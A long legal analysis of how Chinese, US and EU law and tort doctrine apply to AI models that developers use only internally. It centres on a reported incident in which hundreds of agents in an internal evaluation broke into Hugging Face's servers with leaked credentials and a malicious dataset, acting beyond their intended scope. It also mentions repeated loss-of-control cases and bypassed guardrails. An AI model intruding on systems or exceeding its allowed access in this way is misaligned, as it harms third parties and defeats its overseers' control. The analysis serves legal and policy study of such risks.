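The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, research institutions and other bodies that "research, develop, and use" the technology without offering the mainland public a service based on it (unofficial translation in AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023).

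A European developer that wants to keep an internal tool outside the AI Act may have to argue that the tool serves research. A Chinese developer does not have to, because the exclusion covers any "use" by a company, for any purpose, as long as the public gets no service. If the staff assistant's developer were Chinese, the Measures would not apply to the assistant, however capable it was, or to the research model or the test model.

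It is less clear whether the Measures cover the partner-only model, because they do not define "the public". They treat a company that offers its service through a programmable interface as a provider, so a service sold to other businesses can be covered. But access for fifty chosen organisations is narrower than an interface open to any business that registers, so a Chinese developer could plausibly argue that it had released such a model without offering it to the public.

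Once a service is public, the provider's duties also cover the work it did before release. The provider must train with data and base models from lawful sources, and it needs people's consent, or another legal ground, to use their personal information. If workers label training data by hand, the provider must write clear rules for them and check samples of their work. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment and a filing on its algorithm.

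Inspectors can ask a provider to explain where its training data came from. If a company launched a chatbot distilled from an internal research model, inspectors might learn of the internal model from the answer. But they would be asking about data and content, not about whether the internal model could attack another company's computers.

The Measures exist largely to control what the public reads and sees, which helps explain the boundary. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out banned content, and text that only employees see has little effect on public opinion. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) found that the final version was more tolerant of immature services than the April 2023 draft and put more weight on innovation. Leaving out organisations that have not launched anything fits that emphasis on innovation.

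Article 2 limits the scope of the Measures only. The laws they are based on, such as the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, each have their own scope. The Measures are also titled "interim," and later Chinese rules or standards may go further.

### A bill that covers developers but stops only release

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a law that does not depend entirely on release, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Under the act, the Department of Energy would test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold the states use. The act would cover a developer once it took steps to start such a training run, provided the system was for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Kwon and Casper think a system used only to automate a company's own research would arguably qualify.

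Every covered developer would have to take part in the programme and, if the Secretary of Energy asked, hand over code, training data, model weights and details of how it trained the system. A developer that had not complied could not deploy the system. The bill defines deployment as releasing the system, selling it or giving anyone access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Unlike those in the state laws, this definition has no exception for outside testers, so sending a model to an independent evaluator would count as deployment.

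The ban therefore has no effect on a company that never releases its model. However, the bill's fine of at least $1 million a day also applies to a developer that fails to take part or refuses a request, whether or not it has released anything. A company that did not comply for a year would owe at least $365 million. Kwon and Casper therefore go slightly too far in concluding that the bill provides no enforcement mechanism for unreleased systems.

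Kwon and Casper's stronger objection is that the bill is circular. Before the Secretary can request a model's weights, he must know that the developer is covered, which depends on how much computing power the developer used. Normally only the developer knows this. A release usually solves the problem by showing everyone that the model exists. Without a release, they argue, a company could run a very capable system for years in breach of its duty to take part, and the government might learn of it only from a whistleblower.

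This circularity is less of a problem with well-known developers. Few companies can afford training runs of this size, so officials could write to all the well-known ones and ask what models they have. The bill allows requests for any information "necessary to carry out the program", which might include a list of internal models, although all of its examples concern a particular system. For a company that nobody suspects, the bill offers at most a later remedy. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, with proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. Such monitoring could reveal a large training run without the developer's help.

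The bill's definition of a loss of control would also cover the attack on Hugging Face, since it includes any system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. But the bill uses the term to specify what officials must test for, and does not require developers to report such events.

### The measures of June 2026

While Congress debated, the White House created a voluntary scheme through an executive order of 2 June 2026. The order invites developers of certain advanced models to give the government access before public release, for a review of up to 30 days that focuses on cybersecurity and national security. It states that it creates no mandatory licensing, according to a law-firm article published by Mondaq (2026).

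This scheme starts before release, but only for models that are going to be released, so it does not cover a model that a developer plans to use only internally. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organisations. A staggered release would not have affected the internal evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack on Hugging Face.

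Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public days before, with guardrails that Mythos 5 lacked. The department cited reports that people could get around those guardrails, and gave the company 90 minutes to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic could not limit access to US citizens, so it disabled the affected models worldwide. On 26 June the government let it give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. According to the Mondaq article, this was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

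The controls followed a release, and the models they named already had users outside Anthropic. But the legal trigger was access by a foreign national, and the developer's own engineers can be foreign nationals. According to the article, multinational teams may not be free to share such tools with foreign colleagues, even inside the United States. A similar order against an unreleased model could stop the engineers in Dublin from using the staff assistant, even though no customer had ever used it.

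This would be a crude safety rule for internal use. It would restrict who can use a model without requiring anyone to test it, and it would not affect a research model run entirely by US citizens. The government would also have to know that the model existed. In June it acted on reports about a model that the public could try.

### A bill that names internal use

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their June discussion draft already required developers to explain how they make decisions about both internal and external deployment, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office.

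The bill borrows much of its wording from the state laws but changes several of the provisions that weaken them:

- A large developer's published framework must cover how it decides whether to use a model internally at all, not only whether to use it "extensively".
- The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, so a company could not comply by promising very little.
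- Losing control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and so does the theft of its weights.
- The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened.

On this wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack, assuming that its models were above the computing threshold.

The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a licensed outside assessor. The assessor would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would judge whether its precautions were adequate as well as whether it had followed its own rules. The bill extends this assessment to risks from internal use. If the assessor concluded that a model had changed enough to invalidate an earlier finding,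 it would have to tell the government within seven days, so the developer would no longer be the only one deciding which changes matter.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The threshold is high because the bill keeps the states' definition of catastrophic risk almost unchanged. The warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June might not have met that threshold.

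The bill has other weaknesses. It treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but does not specify whether a developer may count faster progress in its own research as a benefit. Most of the duties on internal use apply only to "large" developers, which must have had more than $50 million in revenue over three years as well as $1 billion in AI spending, so a company with nothing to sell would still avoid those duties. As in New York, registration would identify companies but not their models.

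The public report on each model still depends on deployment. For the partner-only model, the developer could delay publication if security required a confidential release, as long as it sent the report to the Commerce Department first.

Another pair of bills, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause the development of systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026). If this secondhand account is accurate, the trigger would be training, so it would not matter whether a model was released or used only internally.

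### Whether federal law will override the states

No federal statute yet overrides the state laws on frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The administration has since tried other means. In December 2025 an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency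 Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Political pressure may have had more effect than legal argument. In February the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). None of these federal moves would replace a state duty on internal use with a federal one.

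As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. "New" could be read to spare laws already in force, but Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. The three areas don't include whistleblowing, so the whistleblower protections for employees in California and Illinois would probably survive.

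The sponsors' June draft had limited state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, answered that companies need consistent rules across all 50 states, and that conflicting rules could drive smaller businesses out of some states (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

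On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. Someone would then have to decide which laws are more protective. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident is clearly weaker than the federal 72-hour one, but it is less clear how Illinois' annual audit compares with the bill's two kinds of outside review.

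The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These duties could apply to the research model even when it does exactly what its developer asks, a case that the states' definition of catastrophic risk mostly leaves out. By the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

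Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but a Republican president can still veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law-firm forecast, reports support for frontier AI rules in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Unless the FRONTIER Act passes before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

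## Liability for harm done by models that were never released

Most liability law applies whether or not a developer has released a model, because harm triggers liability. The exception is product liability, which is the easiest branch for claimants because they do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

### Product liability and the sale

In the United States, state courts developed most of the law of torts, the civil wrongs for which a person can claim compensation. They often follow the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law. Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) applies to sellers in the business of selling the product in question. It makes them strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for physical harm that a defective and unreasonably dangerous product causes to its users or their property. In 1963, California's Supreme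 Court had reached a similar result in a case about a home power tool, holding a manufacturer strictly liable for a defective article that it "places on the market", which is almost the phrase European law uses.

Later courts extended the rule to protect bystanders and to cover companies that lease products, and a 1998 Restatement covers anyone who commercially distributes products. The developer of the partner-only model has probably distributed it, but the staff assistant, the research model and the test model have no seller or distributor.

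Courts justified strict liability partly by arguing that sellers invite the public to rely on their products and can spread the cost of accidents across their customers. Neither reason applies to an internal tool. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product.

California applies a similar limit to injured employees, who normally receive workers' compensation and cannot sue their employer. One exception lets them sue over a defective product that the employer made, but only if the employer had sold or otherwise transferred it to an outsider, who then provided it for the employee's use.

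The fact that an internal model was never sold matters less when it harms people through a product the company sells. If an internal research model sabotaged its successor and the successor injured a customer, the customer could sue over the successor without showing how the defect got there. People whom the internal model harms directly have no product claim.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

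The EU's Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not place the product on the market or put it into service.

Two of the directive's definitions keep that defence from covering every unreleased model. A manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Putting into service means the first use of a product in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody placed it on the market beforehand. The developer of the staff assistant therefore puts it into service when the Dublin engineers start using it, and cannot rely on the defence. Unlike the AI Act's definition, this one does not require use for the system's intended purpose, so even a test in a European office might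 count. A developer that uses the research model only in the United States has probably not put it into service in the Union.

The directive covers internal products more clearly than the AI Act covers internal models, but it compensates few of the people an internal agent might harm. Only natural persons can claim. They can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes, and for the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. A hosting company could recover nothing under the directive for an attack on its servers, but one of its users might have a claim if the attack corrupted family photographs.

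### Negligence towards a stranger

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage, none of which depends on the model's release. Suppose a developer's agents enter a company's servers during a test, as happened to Hugging Face, and the company sues the developer in California.

Hugging Face should be able to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and courts make exceptions only for clear reasons of policy. The companies need not have dealt with each other before, because OpenAI itself created the danger. Courts in some other states also consider whether the victim was foreseeable. Hugging Face has a good argument that it was, since agents in an OpenAI training job had already used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials on 26 May.

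To prove breach, the claimant must identify precautions that a reasonable developer would have taken. OpenAI turned off some safeguards for the July evaluation and went ahead despite warning signs its staff had seen since May. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's own lawsuit in November 2026, uses such facts to argue that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and told the public that it ran such tests under strict control.

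According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. These cases would help prove that the July attack was foreseeable only if some of them happened before it and OpenAI knew about them.

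American courts do not usually accept later repairs as proof of earlier carelessness, so the claimant could not simply point to the monitoring that OpenAI has since added. The claimant would have to show that the same monitoring was practical in July, which is fairly easy because OpenAI was already using it on its internal coding agents.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI responded to the state by saying the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. In a negligence case, that argument would be relevant but not decisive, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held that tugboat owners could be negligent for not carrying radios that could receive storm warnings, even though few tugs had them.

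The developer might also argue that the agents, not the company, caused the harm. OpenAI has described the attack as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This wording covers models that never left the company. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

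The claimant could also be at fault. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a blog post about another suit over the attack, the agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials and then a malicious dataset that made its servers disclose more credentials. If a jury thought that a careful host would have prevented part of this, California law would reduce the award by Hugging Face's share of the blame.

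Damage is the hardest element. Courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to the claimant or its property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost after a gas leak drove thousands of residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. A hosting company would argue that the agents interfered with its servers, which is a strong argument if they deleted data or made machines unusable, but a weak one if they only copied files. From what Hugging Face has disclosed, its case looks closer to copying, followed by a lot of repair work.

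### Abnormally dangerous activities

A company that stores dynamite is liable if the dynamite explodes and injures a neighbour, even if the company stored it carefully and never sold any. This is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Because it doesn't depend on release, applying it to AI would be the most powerful way to make developers pay for harm done by internal models.

The 1965 Restatement's successor volume of 1977 gives courts six factors to weigh:

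- whether the activity creates a high risk of some harm;
- whether the harm is likely to be great;
- whether reasonable care could not eliminate the risk;
- how common the activity is;
- whether it is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should apply strict liability to the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems. He thinks negligence is too narrow because it depends on finding a particular precaution that the developer should have taken. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced models reliably do what their developers intend, so a developer could follow every accepted precaution and still cause a disaster. Under strict liability it would pay anyway, which would give it a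 reason to look for better precautions or delay the project.

*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, finds that developers who neglect leading safety practices already face considerable liability for negligence, while it is uncertain how courts would apply strict liability to AI. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Bryan Choi defends negligence because it focuses on the people who build and manage AI systems instead of the systems themselves.

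The two sides disagree mainly about the third factor. A federal appeals court examined it in a 1990 case about a toxic chemical that had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to the company that had shipped the chemical, because careful maintenance and inspection could have prevented the leak, and negligence law was enough to encourage that care.

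The July attack resembles the tank car in this respect, since OpenAI itself estimates that better monitoring would have raised the alarm before the breach. Evidence that OpenAI was careless weakens the argument that no amount of care would have helped. Weil's case is better suited to an accident that only not building the model could have prevented.

Strict liability of this kind is also limited to physical harm to people, land or belongings, so a host that lost only time and money would face the same obstacle as in negligence. Neither of the two suits over the July attack described below seems to rely on this theory, and no court has accepted it for AI.

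### The developer's staff

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The on-call staff who advised against stopping the run in June were doing their jobs, so OpenAI is responsible for that advice if it was negligent. Likewise, a developer is responsible if one of its engineers carelessly connects an internal model to the wrong tools. An engineer who used the staff assistant to rob a bank for private gain would probably be acting outside the job, though the developer might still be negligent for not limiting what the assistant could do.

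American law confines employment to people, and an AI agent has no legal duty that it could breach, so a court would have to extend employer liability to AI agents by analogy. The case for doing so is that it seems odd for a company to answer for a disobedient clerk but not for 700 disobedient agents. California courts have less need to extend the doctrine, because section 1714.46 already bars the defense that an agent acted alone.

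### Claims for interference with computers

Laws against hacking fit a hosting company's losses much better. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating the intrusion and restoring systems. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act allows similar claims and also allows recovery of legal fees. Both apply to anyone who breaks in, whatever software they use and whether or not they sell it.

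The computer-access statutes are weak here because they require intent or knowledge. The California statute applies to someone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes such access. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. The federal statute also excludes claims for negligent software design, which fairly describes part of the case against OpenAI.

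The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) has proposed two ways round this problem. It alleges that the agents themselves acted knowingly, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge "or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. To support the first allegation, the complaint cites METR's finding that some agents recognised their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". To accept this allegation, a court would have to decide that a model can know something in the legal sense, and then attribute that knowledge to its developer. Section 1714.46 stops the developer from blaming the agents, but it does not obviously make their knowledge the company's.

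Wilful blindness is the more conventional argument. It requires evidence that somebody suspected unauthorised access and avoided finding out. The alerts in May and June show that OpenAI's staff knew of misbehaviour, but not necessarily that they suspected an attack on Hugging Face.

California also recognises trespass to chattels, a claim for interfering with somebody's movable property. *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) concerned a former employee who sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. The state's Supreme Court required actual harm to the computer system. Running code with administrator-level control of a company's servers is a far more serious interference than sending email, so a host might succeed if it could prove intent and show that the intrusion impaired the machines.

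### The same claim in France

Under EU rules, a court generally applies the law of the country where the damage occurred, so a host with its servers and business in France could rely on French law against a Californian developer. Hugging Face has French founders and a Paris office, but the location of the affected servers would matter more.

Article 1240 of the French Civil Code requires people to repair damage they cause by their fault, and Article 1241 extends this to negligence. The claimant must prove the fault, a loss that is certain, and a causal link between them. French law does not generally exclude purely economic loss, so a host that proved the same careless conduct could claim the cost of its investigation, its lost revenue and harm to its reputation.

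Article 1242 may not require proof of fault. It makes people responsible for harm done by things in their custody, and French courts have treated this as a form of strict liability since 1930. A custodian can avoid liability only by proving that the harm had an outside cause it could neither foresee nor prevent, even if it was careful. Its share of liability can be reduced if the victim was also at fault. The courts define custody as use, direction and control. In the *Franck* case of 1941, a car's owner was no longer its custodian after a thief had taken it, so he did not have to pay when the thief killed a postman.

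OpenAI could compare itself to Franck, since it had lost control of its agents. But nobody else had gained control of them, and they were still running on computers that OpenAI owned, where it could have switched them off. If this article applied, the host would have a very strong claim. It is unclear whether the article applies to software, because French courts developed the rule for physical things and have not settled how far it covers intangible ones.

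French law also makes employers answer for their staff, so the advice of an on-call engineer could count against the developer there too.

| Loss | Negligence in California | US hacking laws, if the claimant proves knowledge or intent | Fault under French law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating the intrusion and repairing servers | Doubtful unless the agents damaged property | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue lost during an outage | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes | Yes |
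| Customers who leave later | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes, if the claimant can prove the loss and its cause |
| Punitive damages | Only for malice, oppression or fraud | California's law only, on similar conditions | No |

The French claimant would have more trouble getting evidence. In an American lawsuit, the parties can demand each other's documents and question witnesses before trial. A French court can order a party to produce particular documents, but the claimant usually has to know what to ask for, and the developer holds the records of an internal test.

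The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped with such problems by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The disclosure rule would probably not have covered the test model or the staff assistant, since neither is normally high-risk. The presumption could also have applied to systems that were not high-risk if a causal link was excessively difficult to prove, and an unreleased model might well have met that condition.

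### Who has sued over the attack

Hugging Face had not sued OpenAI by mid-November 2026. In July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked for the agents' complete execution traces and $100 million in computing power. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither. Delangue had said that Hugging Face lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, a Romanian news report that draws on Politico. The $100 million is a demand rather than an estimate of loss, and a court would award that much only if Hugging Face could document losses of that size.

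Nvidia may soon decide whether Hugging Face sues. It agreed in September to buy the company, and Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that the deal should close in the first half of 2027. A company's legal claims normally survive its sale, and the time limits for suing are two years under the federal hacking law and three under California's. But Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, including OpenAI, and might not want to sue a customer.

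LASST sued OpenAI on 29 September, before the state did. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. LASST alleges a breach of the hacking law but sues under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Private claimants can win injunctions and restitution under that law, but not damages, so the suit could not compensate Hugging Face even if LASST won in full. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

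LASST also has to show that it lost something itself. It says that its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators, civil society and the public about the attack. That may be enough, because California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can sue under the same law if it diverted staff time to respond to an unlawful practice, provided the work was separate from preparing the lawsuit.

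California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's suit on 16 November. He does not need to show any loss to the state. His complaint relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a claim against conduct that unreasonably harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. It wants injunctions, restitution, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of about 700 agents as a violation, the two OpenAI entities would together owe $3.5 million, a small sum for a company of that size.

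Neither suit depends on a model having been released. The state's complaint is mostly about conduct before release. It alleges that OpenAI protects its public models but deliberately omits those protections during training and testing. No court has ruled on either suit.

The suits may also produce evidence for anyone who claims damages later. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Bonta's office complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A judge could order the company to hand over more.

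### Losses too large to pay

A developer cannot pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a company with assets of $50 billion is considering a project with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected liability is $500 million, one-twentieth of the expected harm. Liability would give it only a weak reason to be careful, and if the disaster happened, the victims would recover at most 5 per cent of their losses.

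Insurance can raise the amount available, but only up to what insurers will cover. Anthropic said in a 10 November filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI loss. Athrappully (2026) reports this in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, based on a complaint that cites the filing.

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier by letting courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a developer causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. In the example above, suppose a smaller accident of the same kind has a 20 per cent chance of happening. To make up the missing $9.5 billion of expected liability, a court would have to award $47.5 billion in punitive damages after such an accident. That would take nearly all the company's assets, and the award would have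 to be larger if these smaller accidents were less likely.

American courts would probably not allow it. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. If Hugging Face proved losses of $5 million, the limit would usually be $45 million. California also normally requires malice, oppression or fraud, and the fault must extend to the company's officers, directors or managing agents. Weil wants to drop the malice requirement, which would need a change in the law.

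### Waiting for harm

Damages come after a loss, and even careful companies may give less weight to a lawsuit that is years away. The threat of damages can change behaviour beforehand, but it will not deter a developer that thinks its model is safe. Negligence law, the hacking statutes and section 1714.46 already applied when OpenAI ran the July evaluation.

Courts can also issue injunctions against future conduct. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking the court to forbid each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. An order on these terms would cover the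 research model on American servers. Florida has also asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the state's motion is still pending.

A judge who granted such an order would be using a statute on unfair business practices to set AI policy for the whole industry. Many judges would hesitate, especially when the danger is only predicted and the companies have broken no specific rule. The narrower requests have a better chance because they respond to an actual accident, but they may achieve less. For example, LASST wants an order that forbids OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers through its agents. If OpenAI did not know about the July attack while it was happening, the attack might not have breached such an order.

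Some of the harms that worry the critics would never lead to a lawsuit. Hugging Face knew it had suffered an intrusion, and OpenAI admitted responsibility within days. But a government that stole an internal model's weights would not announce where it got them, and people it later harmed with the model might never learn which developer to sue. If one company secretly used the research model to speed up its work, its competitors might fall behind without the public knowing, and there might be no injured person who could sue.

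## Laws that start from training, laboratory work or the company itself

Courts mostly act after somebody has suffered harm, and a law triggered by release may never apply to a model that its developer uses only internally. Legislators who want duties to apply earlier can attach them to the training run, to laboratory work with the model or to the company that does both. Whichever they choose, they have to define what they regulate, give officials a way to learn of it and account for companies that move the work abroad.

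### A training law that California never adopted

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. It would have applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. Before training began, the developer would have had to:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers;
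- be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled;
- adopt a written safety protocol, make senior staff responsible for following it and publish it with any necessary redactions.

The protocol had to set out how the company would test the model and when it would order a full shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, lets companies be vaguer.

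Further duties began when the developer first used the model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. Internal use by any number of people counted, so applying the bill did not depend on the word "extensively", which makes SB 53 hard to apply. Before that first use, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, broadly mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It had to keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and it could not use the model if the risk was unreasonable. Within 30 days of first use, a senior officer had to send the attorney general a signed compliance statement. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked the developer every year.

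The test model would have had fewer duties because evaluation did not count as use, but its developer would still have needed a shutdown plan before training it. Such a plan might have mattered in June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a run could continue despite a security alert. However, each company would have written its own conditions for a shutdown. Managers might also have hesitated to order one over a few misbehaving agents, because a full shutdown meant stopping every copy of the model.

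The bill required a report within 72 hours of certain incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. Nobody had to be hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would have been more likely to qualify than under SB 53, though OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack increased the risk enough.

The drawback of starting so early is that a developer has to plan tests for a model that does not exist yet. It knows the size of the training run and the abilities of its earlier models, but the new model may differ from what it expects. SB 1047 handled this sensibly by requiring a plan before training and a yearly review of that plan, but no assessment of the model itself until the developer wanted to use it.

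### Why computing power has become a weaker guide

Legislators like to use training compute because officials can count it. According to *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compute correlates strongly with ability for a given type of model, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that large training runs also need scarce chips and energy, which governments can track. As long as bigger runs reliably produced better models, officials could also roughly predict a planned model's capabilities.

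Newsom's veto was partly about this threshold. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that the public could get a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company deployed its system in a high-risk setting, according to *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024). That points towards rules based on use, which under the EU AI Act require little of an internal research model. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so the number alone cannot explain the veto.

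The technical case against the threshold grew stronger in the month of the veto, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make that case in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. Models like o1 perform better when they use more computing power to answer, but laws based on training compute do not count that power. The much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. A group of small models working together might be no safer than one large model.

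Even the amount of training compute depends on what a law counts. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 3 × 10^25 to have an older model generate the training data. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 if the law counts both and 8 × 10^25 if it counts only the training, so a model could be covered in one state but not in another with the same threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan see similar problems with failed runs that engineers restart and with models that keep learning while in use. They also ask what should happen if a model above the threshold discovers a design that needs less training compute and its successor falls below the threshold, which could happen with the research model.

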